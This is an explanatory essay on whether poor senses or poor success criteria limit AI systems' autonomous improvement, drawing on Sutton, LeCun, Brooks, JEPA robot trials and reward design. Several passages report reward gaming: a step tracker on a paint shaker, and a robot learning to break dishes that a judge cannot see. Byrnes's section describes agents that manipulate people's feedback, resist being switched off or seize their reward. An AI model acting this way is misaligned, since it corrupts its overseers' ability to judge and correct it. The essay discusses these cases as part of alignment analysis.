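# Senses or success criteria: which limits an AI system's autonomous improvement

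## How a system improves from feedback, and what could limit it

A system improves autonomously when it gets better at its tasks through its own activity, without people supplying each correction. Examples include a program that learns chess by playing against itself, a robot arm that practises a grasp overnight, and a coding agent that runs its own tests and rewrites whatever failed. Each needs information about what its actions did and a definition of success to judge that information by. Researchers disagree about whether today's AI systems are held back by poor senses and the lack of a body, or by missing or wrong definitions of success. Touch sensors and better tests both cost money, and a team that buys the wrong one may see no gain.

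### The loop and its notation

Such a system improves by repeating a loop. It acts, then observes some of what follows through whatever information about the world reaches it, such as camera images, touch readings, program output or text. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a fixed procedure, then applies a success criterion, the rule that determines which outcomes count as success and how much. The system shifts its behaviour towards the attempts that scored well and acts again. For example, when a robot learns to pour water, it tips the jug, a camera records the cup, and a program awards one point if the cup is full and the table is dry. The learning procedure then makes the motions that earned the point more likely.

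Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this loop, and it has a standard notation, which *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) lays out under the name "partially observable Markov decision process":

- S is the set of states, the possible configurations of the world.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and the observation function O gives the probability of each one after a given action in a given state.
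- r is the reward, a number that arrives after each action and that training pushes upward. Applying the success criterion produces it.

A policy, written π, is the system's way of choosing actions. The return adds up the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Because chance affects every step, the goal of training is the policy with the highest *expected* return. Small changes to this formula can affect what the system learns. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise. With γ = 1, it gains nothing by leaving sooner. With γ = 0.99, leaving on the tenth step gives a return of about 0.91, and leaving on the five-hundredth gives less than 0.01. Few systems reach the maximum expected return, and Barto remarks in *Reinforcement Learning* that continued improvement usually matters more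 in practice.

A world is fully observable if the observation always equals the state. Under partial observability, different states produce the same observation. For example, a camera beside an opaque cup records the same image whether the cup is full or empty. Memory sometimes helps, since a robot that has just poured has reason to expect a full cup, but it does not help if the cup later spilled out of view. *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the difficulty as arising when the reward depends on a state that the agent cannot observe directly.

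That account allows the agent and the reward to rely on different senses. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward outside the agent, in its environment, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. A kitchen scale under the cup could therefore supply the reward for pouring even though the robot has only the camera. Poor senses can leave the policy without the information it needs to act well, or the verifier without enough information to score accurately.

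### Two thermostats

A thermostat does not learn, but it has both parts in their simplest form. Its dial sets the success criterion, and its sensor supplies the observation. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general law of feedback control as u = K(r − y). Here r is the reference value (no longer the reward), which in a thermostat is the number on the dial; y is the measured output; K sets how strongly the controller responds; and u is the correction.

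Suppose a household wants its living room at 20 degrees and sets the dial to 20, but the sensor reads 3 degrees high. The heater stops when the reading reaches 20, so the room stays at 17. Next door, the sensor is accurate but somebody has set the dial to 17, so that room also stays at 17.

If x is the true temperature and b is the sensor's error, then the sensor reads y = x + b, and r − y = (r − b) − x. The dial setting and the error affect the heater only through their difference, r − b, which is 17 in both houses. The two heaters therefore switch on and off at the same moments in the same weather, and you can't tell from a record of room temperatures, however long, which part is at fault. Someone has to look at the dial or hold a good thermometer next to the sensor.

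*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inferring what people want from what they do. It models behaviour as the output of a planner p, which turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A chess player who wants to win and plans well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and plans exactly backwards. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the backwards pair of planner and reward function is about as simple as the sensible one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that even with a fixed assumption about how people plan, several reward functions typically fit the same policy.

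The theorem divides behaviour into goals and planning, whereas the thermostat example divides it into goals and sensing, so the two are only parallel. Engineers also have an advantage over anyone studying human preferences, because they can usually open the machine, read the criterion and replace the sensor.

### What counts as the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the part of a system that, if it alone were improved, would raise true performance most. True performance is how well the results match what people want, and someone has to measure it from outside the loop. The reward cannot serve as this measure because a faulty criterion or sensor may have produced it. For the thermostat, true performance is how close the temperature is to 20 degrees on a thermometer that the household has reason to trust.

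The rule that the room settles at r − b gives the result of each possible repair:

| Dial | Sensor error | Room | Room after repairing only the sensor | Room after setting only the dial to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +3 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| 18 | +1 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 23 | +3 | 20 | 23 | 17 |

The top two rows are the houses already described, where the bottleneck is obvious. With the dial at 18 and an error of one degree, both parts are at fault, but the dial is the bottleneck because correcting it gains two degrees, while correcting the other part gains only one. In the bottom row, the two errors cancel, so the room is comfortable and repairing either part alone makes it worse. A drop in performance after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the old part was sound.

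In the first house, turning the dial up to 23 would bring the room to 20 without anyone touching the sensor. But it would be odd to conclude that the dial had been the problem, and the fix would last only as long as the sensor's error stayed at exactly 3 degrees. So "improvement" in the definition has to mean bringing a part closer to its own standard, which is the actual temperature for the sensor and the temperature people want for the dial.

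AI systems don't fit this picture neatly. There is no common unit for comparing a better camera with a better reward function, so the fairest comparison is probably between changes of similar cost. Also, once a team fixes one bottleneck, another part of the system becomes the limit, so an earlier diagnosis may no longer hold.

### The two claims, and their rivals

The claim that senses are the limit means that, for a given system and task, better observations would raise true performance more than a comparable improvement to any other part, with the success criterion left unchanged. This is a claim about O, and often also about A, because embodiment (having a body, physical or simulated, through which the system senses and acts) changes what the system can do as well as what it can perceive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes this kind of claim in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*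 (2025), where he criticizes companies for training robot hands on video without touch.

If success criteria are the main limit, a better rule for computing r would raise true performance most, with the observations left unchanged. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes a position of this kind in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He says that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have no goal, so there is no right thing for them to say.

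Almost everyone agrees that senses and goals both matter, but people disagree about which would help more if improved. The answer can differ between systems. A robot hand might lack touch, while a program that writes essays might lack a reliable way to tell whether an essay is good.

Both claims could also be false of the same system, because another part, such as the learning algorithm, can limit its improvement. A learner that always repeats whichever action has worked best so far may try the best action once, have bad luck, and never return to it, even though it observes every reward and the rewards match exactly what people want. Khurram Javed, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), blames an "algorithmic gap" for current models' failure to keep learning in use. He says that updating a whole network on a single new example damages what it had already learned, and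 that companies work around this by pooling data from many users before each update, which doesn't help someone who wants to teach one copy one particular thing.

Computing power may also limit improvement. A system with good data and the right criterion may still have too small a network or make too few attempts. Feedback may also be slow or expensive. Patel asked Sutton about a company founder whose payoff arrives once in ten years. Sutton answered that a learner can train a value function, a running prediction of the eventual outcome, and treat a rise in the prediction as an early reward. This shortens the wait only if the predictions are good, and the learner still needs some finished cases to correct them.

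### Turing's worry and Wiener's

Both concerns are older than machine learning. In a 1948 passage that Brooks quotes, Alan Turing wrote that a machine should "be allowed to roam the countryside" to have a chance of finding things out for itself. He added that this would seriously endanger ordinary citizens, and concluded that the technology of the day was inadequate for it.

Twelve years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people should make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. One of his examples is a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

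Wiener's well-known remark about purpose concerns machines so fast that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. In the same article, he compares these people to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because no sense of the body's position reaches the brain. A bottle factory set to maximum output can bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. In this example, the factory has the wrong target and the owner gets the feedback too late. Wiener thought each fault made the other worse, which is some reason to doubt that the two can always be neatly separated in practice.

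Their successors seldom argue with each other directly. Brooks did publicly answer an essay of Sutton's in 2019, but they disagreed about how much human knowledge engineers should build into a system. Each also accepts part of the other's argument. Brooks observes that people choose the "ends" in end-to-end learning, and Sutton told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from all its sensations, with reward a small though crucial part. The debate between senses and success criteria is therefore largely reconstructed from arguments that the researchers made separately, often about different machines.

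### The order of the checks

The first question in diagnosing a particular system is whether anyone or anything in the loop can observe success. This comes before any question about the criterion because, if a good outcome and a bad one produce the same observation, any criterion based only on that observation will give them the same score.

Asking people for their judgement does not solve this problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a system that learns its reward function from human comparisons, where two of three outcomes look identical to the human. Suppose a robot puts away dishes and the judge sees only a photograph of the closed cupboard. The dishes inside may be neatly stacked, worth +10, or broken, worth −10, and the judge thinks each equally likely. The judge's comparisons then reveal only the average, which is 0. A learned reward that gives +10 to broken dishes and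 −10 to stacked ones fits those comparisons equally well, and a robot trained on it may learn to break dishes.

Wang and colleagues give a related reason for starting with observation. A controller that receives corrective information more slowly than disturbances arrive will fail however good its control rule is, so they advise engineers to check that the information channel is fast enough before tuning the rule. They compare the channel with the control rule but don't consider the goal. Their argument supports examining the senses early, but it doesn't show that the senses are usually the limit.

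If the system can observe success, the next question is whether the criterion rewards it. One can check this by scoring attempts that people with full information have judged good or bad, and seeing whether the scores agree with those judgments.

These two checks may find a fault in both places, as with the thermostat set to 18, or in neither. They also don't measure how much each fault harms performance. To find that out, someone has to improve one part, leave the others alone, and measure how much true performance changes.

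## The case that senses are the limit

Researchers who think the senses are the limit give different reasons. Some say that AI systems take in too little of the physical world, and others that they take in the wrong part of it. An older worry is that words cannot mean anything to a system that has no contact with the things they name. Each position is backed by good evidence that senses matter to people and animals, but that evidence does not yet show that senses are what limits a particular machine.

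### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks behind much of computer vision and spent 12 years at Meta, makes the first complaint with a sum. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some two million optic-nerve fibres carry about one byte a second each:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports a talk in Paris in which the speaker compared the data a four-year-old has taken in with all the text on the internet. He put both at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and said a person would need 400,000 years to read the text.

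The multiplication is correct, and most of the inputs are reasonable. Sixteen thousand hours in four years is 11 hours a day, which is plausible for a small child. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 720,000 bytes a day, so reading 10¹⁴ bytes would take about 380,000 years.

The figure of one byte a second is doubtful. It implies that the two optic nerves together carry 16 million bits a second, whereas other estimates run from about 1 million to 10 million. Those would cut the child's total to between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes. The total for text should also be lower. English carries only about one bit of information per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before, so the internet's text comes to about 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's total is then between half and six times that of the text. Even this comparison favours the child,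 because it removes redundancy from the text but not from the nerve signal. On LeCun's count, a child takes in about as many bytes in an hour of staring at a wall as in an hour of watching somebody cook.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but says that it is dense with information about how the world works. He is partly right, because a system that learns by prediction can learn only from input in which one part helps to predict another. It would learn nothing from a record of coin tosses, however long, but could learn from a film of a falling bottle, where the early frames help to predict the later ones. However, the byte count then no longer supports his argument, because it doesn't measure how much of this predictable structure the input contains.

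LeCun's own method is also designed to discard a large share of the bytes his sum counts. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why a system that predicts the next word succeeds while one that predicts the next video frame does not. There are finitely many words, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for all possible video frames, and much of what happens next in a video, such as the path of each droplet when a bottle splashes, is not in the input. LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns a summary of each scene that leaves out whatever it cannot predict, including the droplets' paths, and makes its predictions about the summary.

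Children born blind receive almost none of these bytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around a house. This suggests that the amount of data the optic nerve carries is a poor measure of what a learner needs. It doesn't show that the senses in general are unimportant, because these children still learn from hearing, touch and their own movement.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same number of hours of robot video, 15,022, to train world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. They then used the models to plan a real robot arm's movements. With the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, the arm succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift it and 27% of attempts to pick it up and place it elsewhere. Most four-year-olds would do better, but hours are no more reliable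 than bytes for this comparison. The total counts simultaneous footage from several cameras separately, only 6,692 hours of activity came with a record of the robot's actions, and the part of the system that interprets images had already learned from other video.

### What video of hands leaves out

Brooks raises a problem that unlimited video would not solve, because a camera captures very little of what a hand senses. He cites an estimate from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, and some cover a tiny patch of skin and others a wide one. One type detects the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, register stretch and force. Fingers holding an egg gently can look the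 same as fingers about to crush it, so the grip is a case of partial observability, like the opaque cup.

To show what touch contributes, Brooks describes two films from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, fumbles to turn another the right way round, and lights it after about four times as long.

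The films show only one person doing one task, but controlled experiments support the same conclusion. In 1984 Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift a small object between finger and thumb, and varied its surface from sandpaper to silk. People automatically squeezed harder when the surface was slippery, and when the object began to slip, they tightened their grip in less than a tenth of a second. When their fingers were numb, they largely stopped adjusting their grip to the surface.

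These experiments show that human dexterity uses information that a film of the hand does not contain, so a robot that copies the film has to get that information some other way or do the task differently. It is less clear what else they imply for robots. Taking a sense away from someone whose skills developed around it is different from giving a new sense to a machine that learned without one, and the woman with numb fingers did still light the match.

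Brooks's argument from the history of engineering seems stronger. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from data that people already knew how to record. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, camera makers had done something similar for pictures, and people had been writing language down for thousands of years. Nobody has a standard way to capture, store, send or play back touch, so a company that wants a large set of touch recordings must first invent a way to make them. Brooks mentions one attempt, by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed rigidly alongside. The robot hand records touch while the person's fingers control it and feel some of the forces at its joints.

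The complaint also depends on the task. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who guesses from published videos that robots trained on human demonstrations are accurate to between one and three centimetres. Holson points out that this is good enough for folding towels, where a robot can pinch, pull and see whether the cloth lies flat. It would not be good enough for handling matches. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it does so when humanoids are coming. He does not think touch alone would be enough. Most robot learning maps each sensor reading directly to an action, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If so, adding sensors to the usual kind of learner would leave part of the problem unsolved.

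The RoboJEPA trials by Zholus and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence on this. The arm worked from two cameras and a record of its own position, with no sense of touch. When a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters controlled it, the gripper often opened by accident and dropped the object. With larger models it stayed closed. Making the predictor bigger thus prevented many drops that an observer might have blamed on the missing sense of touch. Even the largest model failed half of its lifts, so touch could still help considerably.

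### Words, things and movement

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the older worry its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. He proposed tying some basic words to the ability to recognize their objects through the senses. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can then read that a zebra is a horse with stripes and recognize the first zebra they see. If Harnad was right that symbols need this connection to the senses, then missing senses would limit even a system that only reads and writes.

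An experiment on kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) suggests that seeing may not be enough either. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for about three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness, connected by bars to a small basket that carried the other kitten through the same movements. The two saw much the same things, but only the walker's view changed because of its own steps. The walkers later put out a paw as a surface approached and avoided a steep visual drop, while the riders did neither reliably. The riders caught up after two days of running free in a lighted room.

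This result supports the case for embodiment, but not the case for more video. Both kittens had the observations, but the riders had no control over them. A robot that trains on films of other people's hands also lacks that control. However, Held and Hein tested guided movement rather than understanding in general, they used only ten pairs, and the riders caught up after two days of freedom, despite weeks in the basket.

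Language models are the main evidence against Harnad's worry, as Brooks, who has built robots for most of his career, acknowledges. He writes that they became fluent and good at answering general questions without any of the grounding in experience that researchers had long expected them to need, and that this astonished him. People with bodies wrote the text, so a model trained on it may inherit some grounding secondhand. If so, a system can do without its own senses wherever people have written enough down. Sutton, who complains that language models lack goals, thinks a learning agent could live entirely on the internet.

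Text carries some kinds of knowledge better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of words with those of language models. They took ratings of about 4,442 words from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500, and had the models rate the same words. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through smell or sight, or through actions of the foot or hand. The models agreed with people most on the scales unrelated to the body, less on the senses and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

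The ratings give a fair idea of where the gap lies and fit Brooks's view that hands are the hard part, but they are weaker evidence about bottlenecks. They measure whether a model describes experience as people do, and a model might rate "kick" oddly and still write a correct program or a good summary of a football match. The models trained on images also differed from the others in other ways.

There is also human evidence that one sense can stand in for another. In 1971 Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old Englishman, lost all touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's body is) from the neck down after an illness. His muscles still worked, but at first he could not control them. *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991), by Jonathan Cole, a neurologist who studied him for years, describes how Waterman learned to walk again over many months by watching his legs and feet and thinking about each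 movement. He still had to concentrate whenever he walked, and he fell if the lights went out.

Waterman's case suggests that a missing sense more often makes a task slower and harder than impossible. He could track the position of his feet by watching them, but this was slow and took most of his attention. However, he had walked normally for years before his illness, so he already knew what he was trying to recover. The comparison with robots is also imperfect, because most robot arms measure their own joint angles very well. They usually lack touch, and a camera detects a slipping object late or not at all.

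### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to build his alternative, and raised a reported $1 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company says it aims to develop world models that learn from sensor data, ignore unpredictable detail and plan sequences of actions, for use in factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare. It has said little about products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, quotes AMI's Michael Rabbat as saying in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". RoboJEPA came from Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counted it among AMI's achievements.

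The clearest evidence of AMI's progress is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which starts from a standard JEPA planner. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, z, and a predictor estimates the z that will follow a given action. The system also encodes a picture of the goal as g. It then searches for the series of actions whose predicted end point, ẑ, minimizes the squared distance ‖ẑ − g‖². The system receives no reward, but this distance serves as its success criterion.

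H-JEPA stacks several such models. Each higher level predicts further ahead in less detail, and its predictions serve as intermediate goals for the level below. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, a single-level planner reached the goal in 18% of trials and a three-level stack in 73%. The higher levels still recorded the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead.

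All of these planners worked from the same kind of camera image, so better senses cannot explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that separates the goal measure from everything else. They kept the lowest-level predictor, planned with that level alone, and changed only the encoding in which they measured the distance to the goal. Success in the maze came out as follows, against 18% for the separately trained single-level model:

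| Levels in the trained model | Lowest level plans alone, best higher-level measure of distance | All levels plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

In each of the three models, at least one higher-level distance measure outperformed the lowest level's own. The reason is clear in a maze, where the detailed encoding makes almost every place away from the goal look equally far from it, so the planner cannot tell which way to move. In the coarser encodings, the distance falls steadily along the corridors. A better definition of success therefore raised performance without any change to the observations, as the rival camp would predict. But the effect was modest, and with the three-level model it was within the noise. Most of that model's gain came only when the upper levels also planned, breaking the route into shorter stretches. In two simulated tasks that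 involved moving objects, changing the distance measure brought no clear benefit.

Other work on planners of this type also finds a limit outside the senses. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites analyses in which long plans fail even when the predictions are perfect, and one of these analyses traces the failure to the planning objective. The paper also reports that HWM, a method that plans at several time scales, raised a real robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70%. A better camera would help such planners mainly by improving their predictions, but in those analyses even perfect predictions were not enough.

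The case for senses as the limit gets more support from Zhang and colleagues' move from simulations to video of real robots in many different rooms. Their basic method failed completely. The background was the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder learned to represent the room and dropped the robot arm. The camera had recorded the arm, but the information never reached the planner. They fixed this by also training the model to infer which action had come between two successive encodings, which forced it to keep whatever the robot's own movements change. The parallel with the kittens is loose but suggestive, since the link between movement and view mattered in both cases. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by comparing planned paths with those of human operators, without moving a robot, and they name a trial on a physical robot as the next step.

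None of these systems chooses its own goal. In LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous machine, a fixed module that the system cannot alter computes how good or bad each situation is, and people have to write that module. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that once someone gives JEPA world models goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals." He means this as a safety feature, but the system would also pursue a badly chosen goal.

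When Manyika said that planning needs an objective and that scientists often explore without one, LeCun suggested curiosity as a motive. A system can estimate how reliable its predictions are and try the actions whose results it is least sure of, much as babies throw toys from a highchair to see whether everything falls. This would give a machine a reason to improve its world model without anyone's instructions, but it would not determine which of the outcomes the machine can now predict are worth bringing about. LeCun expects people to keep deciding that, and in the same conversation he compares future AI systems to research assistants whose bosses still tell them what to work on.

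The robot trials show how much can depend on how people state a goal. Brooks's remark that people choose the "ends" applies literally to RoboJEPA, whose operators put the object in the gripper by hand and recorded an image of the result as the arm's goal. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a model that takes written instructions. It beat RoboJEPA at picking up and placing objects, by 53% to 27%, but never lifted one on request. The researchers warn that the two systems differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suspect π0.5 failed to lift objects because the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. If so, a better camera would not have helped it lift anything.

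## The case that the definition of success is the limit

Sutton's argument starts from what a system would need in order to keep learning once people are using it. He set it out to Patel in September 2025, in roughly these steps:

1. A system that learns during its normal life needs some way to tell, during that life, whether what it just did was right.
2. A language model learns from examples of what people said in various situations. Nothing in the examples defines what would have been right.
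3. When the model then talks to a user, it has no ground truth, which here means no fact that could confirm or correct its answer.
4. What the model took from text therefore cannot serve as prior knowledge, because a prior is a first guess at some truth, and here there is no truth to guess at.

He argues that reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it defines the right action as the one that brings reward. A chess program could start from the human belief that a queen is worth nine pawns and learn from its wins and losses whether that is true.

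Sutton makes two complaints here, that the model has no goal and that it never predicts how the world will respond to it and then finds out. He calls both a lack of ground truth, but the second has little to do with reward. A system that predicts the next second of a video and then checks its prediction against the actual footage has ground truth without having any goal. LeCun could accept the second complaint as it stands.

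### Patel's objections

Patel replied that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next word. Sutton rejected this because the next word is the same whatever the model predicts, so the prediction changes nothing in the world. They disagree partly about what "goal" means. Next-word prediction has a very exact success criterion, but it measures resemblance to human text, which is a proxy for being right. A model that met it perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights.

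Patel also pointed out that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a sensible prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said that it would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not change as a result. Patel's counterexample was a model that drops a bad approach halfway through a maths problem and tries another, which looks much like changing course after a surprise. Sutton only repeated his point. Javed was more precise in the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. He granted that new text alters a model's state for the rest of a conversation, but said the failure is that its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned, do not change.

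The objection about mathematics was more effective. Models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so Patel asked why the same training could not extend to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation than to learning about the world, but accepted that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. This is a large concession, because if further training can give a language model a goal wherever people know how to state one, then the lack of a goal comes from training on text alone, and the limit is how many goals people can state in a form a machine can use.

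Patel's last objection was that people learn by imitation too. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no individual could work it out alone, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called such learning a small layer on top of trial and error. The example seems to weaken Sutton's position more than he acknowledged. Hunters who used bad methods went hungry, so the method that survived had been severely tested, and a novice who copies it benefits from a success criterion that somebody else applied. Text may provide some of the same benefit. But a model can't learn from text whether its own latest answer was any good, and Sutton is right on that narrower point.

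### How little he asks of the reward

Sutton told Patel that the reward function "is arbitrary", and he doesn't think that one particular goal is missing. For a chess player, he said, the reward is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals generally it is avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, perhaps with something added for understanding their surroundings.

He thinks most knowledge comes from sensation rather than reward, even for a new employee who has to learn everything about clients and colleagues. He divides an agent into four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out where the agent is now, and a model of the world. Reward most directly shapes the first two. An agent with an excellent reward but poor senses could therefore tell whether it had succeeded but would have little information about why.

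By 2026, Sutton's list of what the field lacks had moved further from goals. He and Javed named continual learning and the ability to form abstractions, learn a model with them and plan. Javed did identify one area where defining success slows progress. AI companies generate synthetic training data to supplement human text, but somebody has to decide which of it is good, and he thinks the supply of experts who can do so is the bottleneck. Citing Sutton only to argue that success criteria matter more than senses therefore leaves out about half of his view.

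### Rewards from consequences

The fullest proposal for better success criteria is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter by David Silver and Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates a proposed action before anyone knows its consequences. If the expert underrates a good but unfamiliar idea, training moves the system away from it, so the expert's understanding limits what the system can learn. They want grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which gives a learner more information than a chef's opinion of the recipe.

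Silver and Sutton's reading of AI history supports the claim that success criteria are the limit. Reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft, where a simulator provides one precisely defined reward. It then did not carry over to open-ended problems, where there are many possible rewards and all seem ill defined. Language models filled the gap by learning from people, but in Silver and Sutton's view, these models lost the ability to discover things for themselves.

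Yet their answer also depends on observation. They expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once agents have rich ways to sense and act, and list dozens of candidates, including profit, exam results, error rates and energy consumption. But an assistant can be rewarded for improving its user's sleep only if it can measure that sleep.

A single signal would make a poor general goal, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a reward that combines several measured signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the combination. They suggest a neural network for the combining, but a weighted sum is enough to show the idea. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward is

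r = w₁ × (thousands of steps a day) + w₂ × (hours of sleep a night)

with both weights starting at 1. The table compares three ways the week might go.

| Week | Steps a day | Sleep | Reward with w₂ = 1 | Reward with w₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 15,000 | 5.5 hours | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| Moderate training | 9,000 | 8 hours | 17 | 33 |
| Tracker strapped to a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 hours | 108 | 124 |

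At first the agent scores hard training above moderate training. When the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 3, and moderate training then scores higher. The scheme is designed to let a few complaints like this redirect a great deal of automatic learning. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay that otherwise welcomes the chapter, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain how the system would choose which observations should count, or which should take priority when two conflict.

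### Byrnes's objection and the replies to it

The paint shaker example comes from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, argues that the scheme doesn't reduce specification gaming, or scoring well without doing what was intended. In the table, the shaker scores higher than both honest weeks for every positive weight on steps. Setting that weight to zero removes the trick but also discards the information about exercise. Byrnes imagines a reward with a hundred adjustable weights, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help because every setting would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible.

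Silver had argued on a podcast that a system able to register people's distress would change course long before it covered the world in paperclips, the standard example of a machine that takes a foolish order literally. Byrnes answers that such an agent could also score well by forcing people to give happy signals, or by altering them so that they do.

His worst cases assume an agent that can outwit the people who try to switch it off. He accepts that, until such an agent exists, engineers can train a system, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He even says that the lack of a safe reward will not stop companies from building powerful and profitable agents. His argument is therefore a warning about where the method leads, but only weak evidence that bad criteria are limiting the performance of present systems.

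One reader argued in the comments that success criteria would hold back autonomous improvement. If rewards favour research papers that merely look good, the reader said, AI systems doing research will produce such papers, and progress will stall until someone fixes the reward. Byrnes suggested paying the reward only when people are sure that they won't regret it. For example, an agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward once the money was in the bank and the owner had checked how it got there. The commenter thought that so much human grading would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the work itself would be fully automatic, and that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

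This answer requires an agent that can learn from rewards that arrive rarely and late. Byrnes thinks future agents will be able to. He makes an exception for AI safety research, where he expects an agent to learn to convince its judges, who have accepted bad arguments before. By the end, he and the commenter disagreed mainly about how much valuable work is easier to check than to do, and the commenter thought a great deal of it was.

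An agent that earns the billion and later seizes control of its reward has done very badly by the standard of true performance. Its success criterion would be the bottleneck, although its earnings would give no sign of the problem until the end.

### A task that no ordinary reward can express

Byrnes worries that people will choose the wrong reward. Some tasks have no right reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current state and action. David Abel and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for each of three ways to specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking whole sequences of events.

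A small example shows why. A delivery robot passes two doorways on every round. Its owner wants it to keep to the same side at both, so that people know where to stand, and doesn't care which side. Whichever side it takes, it ends up in the same place afterwards. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first doorway on the left and on the right, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. The robot can then earn:

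- L₁ + L₂ or R₁ + R₂ by doing what the owner wants
- L₁ + R₂ or R₁ + L₂ by switching sides

The first two totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the last two. So no numbers the engineer picks can make both good patterns score higher than both bad ones. Discounting the later rewards doesn't change this, because it shrinks L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

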